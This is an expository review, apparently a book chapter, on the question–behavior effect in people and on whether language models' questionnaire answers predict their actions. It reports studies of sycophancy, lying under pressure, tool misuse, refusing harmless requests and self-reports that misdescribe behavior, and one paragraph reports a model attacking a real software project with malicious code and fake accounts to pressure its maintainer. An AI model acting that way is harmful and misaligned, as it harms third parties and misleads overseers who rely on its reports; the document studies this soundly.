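Answering a questionnaire about an act can change how often people later perform it, which psychologists call the question–behavior effect. In a 2006 study, Williams, Block and Fitzsimons asked some students whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26% of these students reported exercising, compared with 14% of students they had not asked. Both figures are self-reports, but other studies have found the effect in health checks, vaccinations and purchases.

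Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, combined 116 tests with almost 55,000 participants and found an average effect on behaviour of d = .24, with a confidence interval of .18 to .30. In the example of 200 app users, about 56 of the 100 who answered a question about their intentions would refuse tracking, compared with 44 of the 100 who were not asked one. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable acts, and among students.

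Nobody has convincingly explained why asking people about a behavior can change it. The questions may bring an existing attitude to mind, which would fit the finding that they can reduce a behavior among people who dislike it. They may also make people uncomfortable about the gap between what they do and what they think they should do, or lead them to imagine the act, which makes it feel more likely. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations, but they had to rely on indirect measures, such as outside ratings of how uncomfortable participants probably felt.

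Researchers also dispute the size of the effect. Wood and colleagues included only published studies, whose results were spread asymmetrically around the average, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results remain unpublished. They defended the restriction by saying they mainly wanted to explain differences between studies, not to estimate the average. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, put the average at only .14 and found smaller effects in more carefully controlled studies. An average of .14 would reduce the difference among the app users from 12 people in 100 to about 7.

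Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed randomized trials and found many possible sources of bias, but concluded that these had not substantially affected the result. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) updated that review in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* after the appearance of several large preregistered trials, whose designers had recorded their plans in advance. They still concluded that the effect described in the title exists.

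Even a small effect of asking questions matters when the treatment has an effect of only .36. In most experiments on attitude change, both groups answer the same questions, so the effect of asking largely cancels out of the comparison. It doesn't cancel if the questions change behavior only when combined with the treatment, for instance because a question about exercise reminds people of a message they have just read. The treatment would then look more effective in the study than it would be among people who received the message without a questionnaire. Researchers can check for this by giving the questionnaire to a random half of each group and measuring everyone's behavior.

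## Do language models' questionnaire answers predict what they do?

Researchers who try to change people's attitudes know that existing attitudes predict behavior moderately well, but those who study language models first had to find out whether questionnaire answers predict behavior at all. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested models as released, with no persona or instruction to favor a value, and compared the models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in other tasks.

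Most teams found weak relations between models' answers and their actions. Their figures aren't directly comparable with Kraus's average correlation of .38 for people, because his figure describes differences between respondents, while some of the new studies compare different values within one model or repeated runs of one model. Nobody tried to change the models' answers in these studies, so the results can't show whether actions change when answers do.

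### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4. It placed each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory, such as social power, equality and loyalty, in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. For each value and setting, the model rated how much it agreed with the value. In a separate prompt, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

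The ratings and choices disagreed in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases per model. That sounds low, but the models accepted most values and usually chose the actions that expressed them, so many ratings and choices would have matched by chance. Shen and colleagues report F1, a score that ignores the cases where a model accepted the value both times:

F1 = 2 × (rejected both times) / (2 × (rejected both times) + mismatches)

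The average F1 was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at .56, and lowest for GPT-3.5-turbo, at .18. Random answers would score about .30. The published figures also allow a rough conversion to phi, the correlation for two yes-or-no variables. For GPT-4o-mini, they imply approximately this table:

| | Chose the action against the value | Chose the action expressing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the value | 740 | 729 | 1,469 |
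| Accepted the value | 415 | 5,508 | 5,923 |
| Total | 1,155 | 6,237 | 7,392 |

phi = (740 × 5,508 − 729 × 415) / √(1,469 × 5,923 × 1,155 × 6,237) ≈ .48

The same method gives a phi of about .24 for GPT-3.5-turbo and between .37 and .42 for the other five models. GPT-3.5-turbo has the lowest phi largely because it chose the action that expressed the value about 97% of the time, which left little variation to predict. For the other models, the relation between answers and actions is roughly as strong as the average relation between people's attitudes and behavior, and for GPT-4o-mini it is somewhat stronger. Part of this relation may come from a few values, such as social power and wealth, that models tend to reject in most settings.

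This is a stricter test of agreement than LaPiere's, because it matches each answer with a choice about the same value in the same setting. But choosing between two written descriptions is closer to answering another questionnaire than to acting. The descriptions are also open to interpretation. When asked about work in India, one model disagreed with the value "social power" but chose an action in which a team leader makes decisions, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Many people who dislike dominating others would do the same if they led a team. Human raters judged 88% of a sample of the actions to be correct, so faulty descriptions could account for some of the mismatches.

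Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used a similar criterion and also tested people. They gave the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and to 47 Americans. Both groups then answered multiple-choice questions about dilemmas from Reddit, on subjects such as careers, money and relationships. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value. The researchers compared how often respondents chose each of Schwartz's ten values with the questionnaire scores. The correlation was .32 for models and .41 for people.

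The difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people, because a profile has only ten values. With ten points, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .41 runs from about −.30 to .83.

This study also could not have ranked the models by their behavior, because their choices were almost identical. The choices of every pair of models correlated at .99 to 1.00, whereas those of pairs of people correlated at anywhere from −.79 to .98. Some of the human variation was probably noise, since each person answered only about 110 dilemmas and gave the same answer to a repeated dilemma 69% of the time. Averaging over people removes much of that noise, and their average choices correlated with the models' at .99. The dilemmas may therefore have been strong situations, in which one option usually looked like better advice whatever the respondent's values.

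When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked for the action that best expressed it, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, so the weak correlation for models doesn't mean that they failed to understand the options. The models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held the value.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose between tasks and then had to perform the one they chose. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, and the models picked the shorter one more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. To show that it predicts behavior, a questionnaire about preferences would have to predict choices like these, not just other stated preferences.

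### Values in replies to users

Song and colleagues measured behavior by the probability of prewritten replies, which falls between a questionnaire and free writing. They took 520 replies to 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing benevolence, for example, if people with higher benevolence scores tended to rate it as more similar to their own thinking.

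In the 2026 revision of the study, the value rankings from the models' replies had an average correlation of .31 with those from the 40-item PVQ and .28 with those from the 21-item version. For personality, the average correlations were .26 with the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and .11 with the ten-item version. The correlations for values varied widely between models. With the 40-item PVQ, the correlation was .72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model but −.08 for the smaller Qwen 3. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on the 40-item PVQ.

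These correlations concern the order of values within each model, as in the study of Reddit dilemmas. They don't show whether a model that scores higher on benevolence than other models also writes more benevolent replies.

One possible explanation is that the replies and the questionnaires measure different things. To check this, Song and colleagues used four fifths of the human raters to link replies to values and traits, then tested the links on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested everyone. People identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, so the two measures are related in people. The models' test differed somewhat, though, because people rated how much a reply sounded like them, which is another self-report, while the models' scores came from the probability of producing the reply.

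### Traits and behavior across repeated runs

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, studied personality in 12 models, ranging from a small Qwen 2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (Pengrui Han, who led this study, is not the Han who tested household robots.) The models completed the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. They also did tasks adapted from psychology:

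| Behavior | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, given rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones |
| Social bias | Matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" |
| Honesty | Answered factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again on review |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after reading a user's opposite opinion |

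Research on people suggested which traits should go with which behaviors, such as more self-regulation with less risk-taking and more agreeableness with more sycophancy. In language models, only about 24% of the relations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, about what chance would give. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its relations in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but their confidence intervals included 50%.

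The percentages for single models test an unusual kind of ranking, in which the respondents are repeated runs of one model. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times, using three ordinary system prompts, three settings for the randomness of the output and three repetitions. A positive result for GPT-4o would mean it turned over fewer cards in the runs where it gave itself higher scores for self-regulation. But those runs differ only in prompt, randomness setting and chance. If one person took a questionnaire 27 times in a week, the small differences between her answers would also be a poor guide to her behavior.

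Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes this problem worse. It reduced the variation in Big Five scores by 40% in a study that compared six small models before and after the training. Stable answers may be good for a questionnaire, but they leave less variation between runs to correlate with behavior. The study also pooled models into groups, which adds variation between models but mixes it with variation between runs.

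Some of the tasks are closer to actions than others. The sycophancy task tests whether the model gives in to a user, but in the card game the model only states a choice, and half of the honesty test compares two of its own confidence ratings. All the tasks are much narrower than the traits the questionnaires measure. Ajzen and Fishbein would expect a general trait to predict a single card game poorly even in people, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tests whether the weak results come from such broad questions rather than from the models.

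### Do models that score higher act accordingly?

A company that wants to choose the least biased of several models needs a questionnaire that ranks models correctly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models, including several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, as one respondent. They compared three established questionnaires with tasks that users might plausibly give a model:

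| Questionnaire | Task | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Differences in stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighborhoods to white and Black users | Whether white users got better-off areas |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on moral dilemmas | Whether the advice favored a moral value, such as care |

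The criteria here are tasks the models did for a user, so they count as actions. The rank correlations between questionnaires and tasks were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in their work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women contained many words about warmth and caring. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but give more biased housing recommendations.

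One model couldn't follow the task instructions well enough, so these comparisons include only 16 models. With that many, a correlation has to reach about .50 in either direction to be statistically significant, so some of the negative correlations may be due to chance. Even so, they don't support choosing a model by its score.

Unreliable answers are part of the problem. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model they tested gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. But random error only pulls a correlation toward zero, so it wouldn't make less prejudiced answers go with more biased behavior. The team suggests that blunt questions about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. A large model may have had more of this training, or learned more from it, while still picking up the stereotypes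 in its training text.

Poor compatibility between the questionnaires and the tasks may also matter. The questionnaires concern beliefs about groups, while the tasks measure word choice and neighborhood selection. For example, a model can reject the claim that women try to control men and still describe a female student as warm.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to remove this difficulty by writing a questionnaire about what language models do. The 300 items covered tendencies such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily with users and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis, a method for finding items whose scores rise and fall together, produced five tendencies:

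- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- Guardedness: caution, including refusal of ambiguous requests
- Boldness: originality and strong opinions
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help

For the behavioral criterion, each model replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests, making 2,500 replies in all. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five tendencies, and three AI models rated all of them. The correlations across the 25 models were:

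| Tendency | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | People's and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

This is a direct test of ranking that uses freely written replies as the criterion and combines many replies for each model. The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18, so a moderate average relation is unlikely. The results for single tendencies are much less certain. For responsiveness, boldness and verbosity, the intervals include the .38 that Kraus found for people, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Several of the 25 models also came from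 the same developers, so there were fewer than 25 independent respondents.

Models' questionnaire answers failed most clearly at predicting guardedness. People's ratings of guardedness had a reliability of .62, which would have allowed a correlation of up to about .79, and people and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. Yet the models' own answers didn't help to identify the cautious ones. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

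Verbosity is a partial exception. The correlation between self-reports and behavior was .40 (confidence interval −.18 to .70), and would be about .71 if both measures were perfectly reliable. The self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12), but were somewhat better at predicting how often it offered further help (r = .35).

This limited success may also depend on the form of the questions. On some of the 300 items, the model chose what it would do in a described situation instead of rating a statement. The models' rankings on the two kinds of items were unrelated for the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −.07. A company looking for the most cautious model could therefore pick a different one if it used scenarios instead of ratings.

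### Why the answers look coherent

A model's questionnaire answers can be consistent enough to suggest a stable disposition and still predict little of what the model does. Jung and colleagues found that models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (r = .47), as people do. Contreras wrote a questionnaire measuring five tendencies, and each measure had a reliability of at least .93.

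Another explanation, proposed by Song and colleagues, is that models recognize what an item measures. The BFI statement "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness. If training has taught a model to present itself as agreeable, it can answer every such item favorably. One of the real questions in the study concerned someone who went to the cinema with a friend every week and was unsure about inviting a girlfriend. Replies to it may express agreeableness, but its wording doesn't make the trait obvious.

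To test recognition, the team showed seven models an item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. The average F1 score was between .69 and .83 on the four questionnaires but only .09 on the replies. A program that measures similarity in meaning also did better on the questionnaires, matching 77% to 81% of their items to the right value or trait, compared with 11% to 26% of the replies.

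The models were also more consistent in their questionnaire answers than in their replies. On the 40-item PVQ, the value an item measured accounted for 53% of the variance in a model's ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. On the BFI, the figures were 49% and 9%. In the replies, the value accounted for about 4% of the variance, no more than chance.

That contrast makes the questionnaires look worse than they are, because the replies are noisy measures of people's values too. When the team used people's ratings of the replies instead of the models' probabilities, the value accounted for 8% of the variance, more than the 2% expected by chance but far less than 53%. The models therefore lacked a pattern that people showed only weakly.

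The strongest evidence for the explanation is an experiment in which Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ and the BFI to make the subject of each item less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say."

| | PVQ, original | PVQ, rewritten | BFI, original | BFI, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by models (F1) | .70 | .63 | .85 | .68 |
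| Variance explained by the value or trait | 53% | 43% | 49% | 24% |

After the items were rewritten, answers became less consistent in all eight models on the BFI but in only five on the PVQ, where the average drop was not statistically significant (p = .08). Models still recognized most of the rewritten items, so the experiment may understate how much recognition contributes to consistency. On the other hand, a rewritten item may be a worse measure of the trait. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation, so people's answers might become less consistent too. But agreement between the questionnaires and the replies also increased, which would be surprising if the new items were simply worse.

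A model's answer can be accurate even if the model can identify which trait the question measures. People can also tell that a question about a forgiving nature concerns agreeableness, and their answers still predict some of what they do. Prediction suffers when a model's answers depend on wording that reveals the trait, but its replies to users depend on something else. Ajzen and Sexton similarly argued that people's attitudes predict behavior best when the same beliefs come to mind as they report their attitudes and as they act.

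In a July 2026 security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the case in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026). Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Five of the six other models tested did the same.

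### When AI judges agree with self-reports

Having people rate thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so researchers often use other AI models instead. Contreras used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, and none of them rated models from its own developer. For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher using only AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire predicted responsiveness fairly well.

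Developers train the AI judges and the models they rate in similar ways, so both may have learned the same idea of a good assistant. A model could then describe itself according to this idea, and a judge could reward replies that fit it, even where people judge those replies differently. Self-reports and AI ratings still correlated at .67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these features don't explain the agreement.

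The evidence for a shared bias is weak. Self-reported responsiveness correlates more strongly with AI ratings (.53) than with people's ratings (.18), but the difference is statistically significant only without a correction for multiple tests (p = .04), and the other four tendencies show no such clear pattern. People and AI judges also agreed fairly well about responsiveness (.59). If self-reports and both sets of ratings all reflected a single quality, self-reports should correlate with people's ratings at about .31 (.53 × .59) or more. The observed .18 is lower, but with only 25 models the gap could be due to chance.

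The AI judges' bias toward length is easier to see. Their ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people's ratings, although the scale was supposed to measure unrequested additions. Using several AI judges doesn't solve this problem, because judges that agree can still share the same bias. A developer using AI judges to check a privacy questionnaire should therefore have people rate some of the same replies. Song and colleagues avoided the need for judges by using prewritten replies, because they considered labels for freely written ones too prone to error.

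## Does asking a language model about the exact behavior improve prediction?

Most of the questionnaires that failed to predict models' behavior asked about something broader than that behavior. Research on the contraceptive pill showed that this kind of mismatch is enough to ruin prediction in people. Contreras matched the questions to the behavior more closely by asking models about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers, but those questions didn't name the requests in the behavioral test.

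In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues wrote questions that did name the task. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen, on the four kinds of task that Han and colleagues used. The models played 20 rounds of the card game, answered 52 moral dilemmas and 30 factual questions, and took six tests of implicit bias.

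### A matched and an unmatched questionnaire

For each task, Kocielnik's team wrote 13 items based on the theory of planned behavior (TPB). Four measured attitude, and three each measured subjective norm, perceived control and intention. The models also completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory. These two items both concern risk-taking in the card game:

| Questionnaire | Item | Elements that match the behavior |
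|---|---|---|
| TPB | "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently," with the card game and the next 20 rounds named | All four |
| Big Five | "I see myself as someone who worries a lot" | None |

The team expected models that worry more to turn over fewer cards, but the Big Five item doesn't mention cards, games or risk.

Each set of TPB items came in two versions that named different strategies. The strategies were loss-averse or gain-seeking play in the card game, and independent judgment or deferring to the user when uncertain in the sycophancy task. Each model ran both versions in 27 settings like those Han and colleagues had used, for a total of 54 runs per task. The team scored how well the behavior in each run fit the strategy named in the questionnaire, and correlated this score with the model's ratings. As in Han and colleagues' study, r describes differences between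 runs of one model, not between models.

### One conversation or two

In same-session testing, the model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation. In separate-session testing, the task began in a new conversation with no trace of the questionnaire. Nobody told the models to act consistently with their answers. The average correlations were:

| Task | TPB measure | TPB, same session | TPB, separate sessions | Best Big Five trait, same session |
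|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | .06 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.03 |

Within one conversation, the matched questions predicted behavior far better than the Big Five did on the first three tasks. Their average correlation was .40, not far below the .47 that Armitage and Conner found between people's intentions and behavior, although the human figure compares different people.

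Separating the conversations removed most of this success. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66), still had clearly positive correlations when averaged over all tasks. The larger Qwen 3 model's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. The figure of .53 for honesty also depends on a few models. Three had correlations between .86 and .97, but seven were at .15 or lower, so the median was at most .15.

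A developer usually needs the separate-session result, because she gives the assistant a privacy questionnaire in one conversation and it drafts customer replies in thousands of others.

### A shared cause, or priming?

Kocielnik and colleagues consider two explanations for a correlation between a model's answers and its actions within one conversation. The first is a shared cause, since training may have given the model a stable tendency that affects both. In that case, the correlation should persist when the answers and actions come from separate conversations. The second is priming, in which the questions and the model's own answers change what it does because they are still in the text from which it predicts its next words. A correlation due to priming should disappear when that text is removed.

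To tell these apart, the team checked whether each model answered and behaved similarly in the two kinds of session, by correlating results from matching runs:

| Task | Self-reports across sessions | Behavior across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | .52 | .98 |
| Honesty | .81 | .45 |
| Card game | .23 | .41 |
| Sycophancy | .59 | −.02 |

The questionnaire changed the models' behavior on sycophancy quite a lot, even though they described themselves fairly consistently. It did not change their behavior on implicit bias, and its effect on honesty was in between.

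The averages across models are easier to interpret than these correlations:

| Questionnaire before the task | Answers changed to agree with the user | Cards turned over, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| TPB, independent judgment or loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| TPB, deferring to the user or gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| None | 55% | 8.9 |

In the card game, questions about seeking gains more than doubled the number of cards the models turned over. The sycophancy results are harder to explain because every questionnaire reduced sycophancy, even the one about deferring to the user, so the models weren't simply adopting whichever strategy they had read about. The Big Five Inventory, which mentions neither users nor disagreement, cut the sycophancy rate from 55% to 17%. These effects are far larger than the question–behavior effect in people. The design can't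 show whether the questions or the models' own answers caused them. Giving a model the same questions with someone else's answers filled in would help separate the two.

The averages also suggest how the correlation for sycophancy arose. The models' behavior fit the named strategy perfectly after the questions about independence, but less than half the time after the questions about deferring. Because the models tended to endorse independence, their ratings were also higher for the questions about independence. Without a questionnaire, they gave in to the user more often than not, so their behavior no longer matched the independence they endorsed.

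A company that tests a model for sycophancy right after asking the model about it could therefore find almost none, even if the model often gives in to the company's customers.

### How much do the correlations prove?

Using two strategies per task can produce a large correlation from very little information. For example, a cautious model might turn over 8 of the 32 cards in every run, and rate the loss-averse strategy 6 out of 7 and the gain-seeking strategy 2. Its behavior would score .75 for fit with the loss-averse strategy and .25 for fit with the gain-seeking one. Over 54 runs, the correlation between ratings and fit scores would be 1.00, but this would show only that the model prefers the strategy it follows. If the ratings were reversed, the correlation would be −1.00.

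Kocielnik and colleagues report that the runs for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias fall into two clusters, one for each strategy. For these tasks, counting each model once is safer than relying on the size of r. In same-session testing, the correlation was positive in 10 of 11 models for honesty and in 8 of the 10 models with sycophancy data. If a coin flip decided the sign of each model's correlation, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time for honesty and 11% for sycophancy.

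The team's own check gave a similar result. For each setting, they subtracted the rating of one strategy from the rating of the other, did the same with the behavior, and correlated the two differences. The correlation was .46 for the card game but −.02 for sycophancy, where how strongly a model preferred independence to deference did not predict how much its behavior differed after the two questionnaires. The check doesn't work for honesty because a model can follow both strategies there, reporting calibrated confidence and keeping its confidence stable.

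The card game has the weakest of the three positive correlations but provides the best evidence that answers tracked behavior within a conversation. Its correlation grew in the stricter check, and higher ratings went with closer behavior even among runs in which the model named the same strategy.

The choice of TPB measure also makes some results look stronger. Before comparing the questionnaires, the team assigned a main measure to each task, which was perceived control for the card game and subjective norm for sycophancy. Those measures correlated with behavior at .14 and .19, while the figures of .22 and .47 come from intention. Intention is a reasonable choice, since the theory treats it as the direct cause of behavior and the team reported it for every task. The average correlation over the three tasks is about .43 with intention and about .36 with the assigned measures. The choice therefore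 affects the sycophancy result much more than the overall conclusion.

The team's method of counting implicit bias results is harder to defend. They report that 41 of 77 correlations were statistically significant and in the direction theory predicts. Eight of the 41 are negative correlations for implicit bias, where models that rated unbiased sorting more highly produced less of it. The team counts these as successes because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But in people, stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation. Without those eight, 33 of the 77 correlations support the theory.

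The negative result also has a simpler explanation. Most of the models sorted words by stereotype whichever strategy the questionnaire named. If they also rated unbiased sorting above fast, intuitive sorting, their ratings would be highest for the strategy their behavior matched least. That would be enough to produce a strong negative correlation, even if trying to be fair doesn't make a model more biased. In the stricter check, the correlation for implicit bias was slightly positive (.16).

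### Was the comparison with the Big Five fair?

The Big Five had little chance of predicting behavior in this design. The matched questionnaire came in two versions that drew different answers, but the Big Five Inventory was the same in every run, so any differences in a model's Big Five scores had to come from the system prompt, the randomness setting or chance. Scores from matching runs in the two kinds of session had correlations between .01 and .10 for the five traits and between .33 and .62 for the TPB measures.

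If .10 is a fair estimate of a trait's reliability, its measured correlation with behavior could not exceed about .32 (√.10), even if the trait completely determined the behavior. At a reliability of .01, the limit would be .10. The near-zero results are therefore weak evidence about whether broad traits predict what models do. They mainly show that a model's personality scores don't vary in a repeatable way when nothing meaningful about the model has changed.

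Differences between models are a better test of a general trait, and the Big Five had one notable success in predicting them. Models with higher neuroticism scores turned over fewer cards, with a standardized weight of .63, compared with .24 for the intention to follow a named strategy. But this was one of eight tests, each with only 11 models, and openness had a large weight in the wrong direction for implicit bias. Matched questions may be better for predicting how one model's behavior shifts between conditions, but no better for choosing among models.

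### Questions and scenarios with the same content

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested this more directly in language models. They started with questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote 155 of them to be about giving advice. For example, a statement about seeing the other person's side when angry became one about advising angry people to do so. They then turned each statement into scenarios in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that doesn't. They kept only the scenarios that three people agreed tested the statement, which left 2,262.

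Twenty-five models rated the statements and advised users in the scenarios. They gave the advice in their own words but were told to recommend one action. A model's rank on the questionnaire often did not predict its rank in the scenarios. Ajzen and Fishbein would expect this design to predict well, because it matches the subject of each question to the behavior and combines many acts for each trait.

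The team also found that every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence, for the reason Campbell gave in defending LaPiere's hotel owners. The analysis included only scenarios on which people were divided, so the impulsive action was often sensible. A model could recommend it and still truthfully describe itself as favoring caution in general. The failure to rank the models doesn't have this problem, because all of them faced the same scenarios.

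### Does the model know something about itself?

The closest later study gave models even more detail. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine established tests of behavior, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They asked each of nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, to predict how often it would show the tested behavior under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each of many school and university subjects. The correlation between predicted and actual rates measures how well the model predicts which subjects it is most likely to give in on.

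Specific questions helped. When models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was .04, and when they saw the exact test questions it rose to .24. But Blandfort and Pawar added comparisons that earlier studies lacked:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | .04 |
| The model on itself, with its own past results | .19 |
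| The model on itself, with the exact questions | .24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact questions | .28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact questions | .35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | .53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behavior as well as asking it about itself. Its answers also fit other models' behavior almost as well as its own. The exact questions seem to have helped because they contain information about the situation, which any capable reader can use. For example, a question about a hard physics problem suggests that any AI will waver.

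Asking people about the exact behavior is supposed to improve prediction because it brings up their own reasons for acting. A woman can predict whether she will take the pill much better than her neighbor can. Asking language models about the exact behavior also improved prediction, but the answers revealed little that was particular to the model.

Asking in the second person clearly lowered predictions on tests where a high rate is harmful. Models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions.

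A small part of the prediction may still be specific to the model. After the researchers statistically removed what other models' behavior could predict, a model's answers to the exact questions still correlated with its behavior at .12 (confidence interval .05 to .20). In some tests, there was little model-specific behavior to predict because all the models behaved alike. For example, they largely found the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge would hardly help a model predict its mistakes. Models differed much more when they had to follow a company's policies while using tools, but their self-predictions were weak there too.

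### Letting models answer "it depends"

A question can also match a behavior by allowing the same kinds of answers. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mind the Gap* with 24 models and 16 values that AI companies want their models to have, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For every pair of values, the models first said which should take priority. They then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI that monitors a medical trial should report a lie. For each model, the researchers ranked the values once from its statements and once from its choices, then correlated the two rankings.

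They varied whether a model had to pick one of the two options or could also answer that both were equal or that it depends:

| Statements about values | Choices in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varied widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one | Markedly higher |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

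For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about .2 to about .7 when the model could decline to rank two values in the abstract. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 16 values, but agreement rose across the models as a group.

The likely reason is that a forced choice turns indifference into an apparent preference. A model with no settled priority between privacy and creativity has to name one when asked which matters more, and its answer may depend on the wording. Mahajan and colleagues based their rankings only on comparisons in which a model favored one value. They left out neutral answers, which made up at least 48% of each model's statements and nearly all of them for some models.

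The same rule, which discards neutral answers, explains much of the drop in correlation in the last row. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in almost every dilemma, which left too few choices to rank 16 values reliably. A model that answers "it depends" when asked about two values and again in a dilemma between them is consistent, but the rule discards both answers. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models acted against their stated values.

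Identical response formats do not reliably improve prediction. Agreement was best when the formats differed and worst when they were identical and included neutral options. Format can also make agreement look better than it is. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a ranking based on seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes correctly predicted 94% of their other choices of the same kind, but the study still reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed more concerned about others and the environment in tasks designed to measure preferences than in games, where they favored their own payoff more than those preferences implied. Their choices in one game did help predict their choices in another.

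It makes more sense for the behavioral test to match the format of the assistant's real work and for the questionnaire to record indifference. If the assistant can ask a customer before sharing a medical detail, the test should allow that too, and the developer should count asking as a behavior instead of discarding it. She can then check whether the model asks in the same cases where it answered "it depends". If the assistant has to reply without asking anyone, a forced choice is the right test, even for a model that would avoid choosing if it could.

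## When a language model is steered, do its answers and its actions move together?

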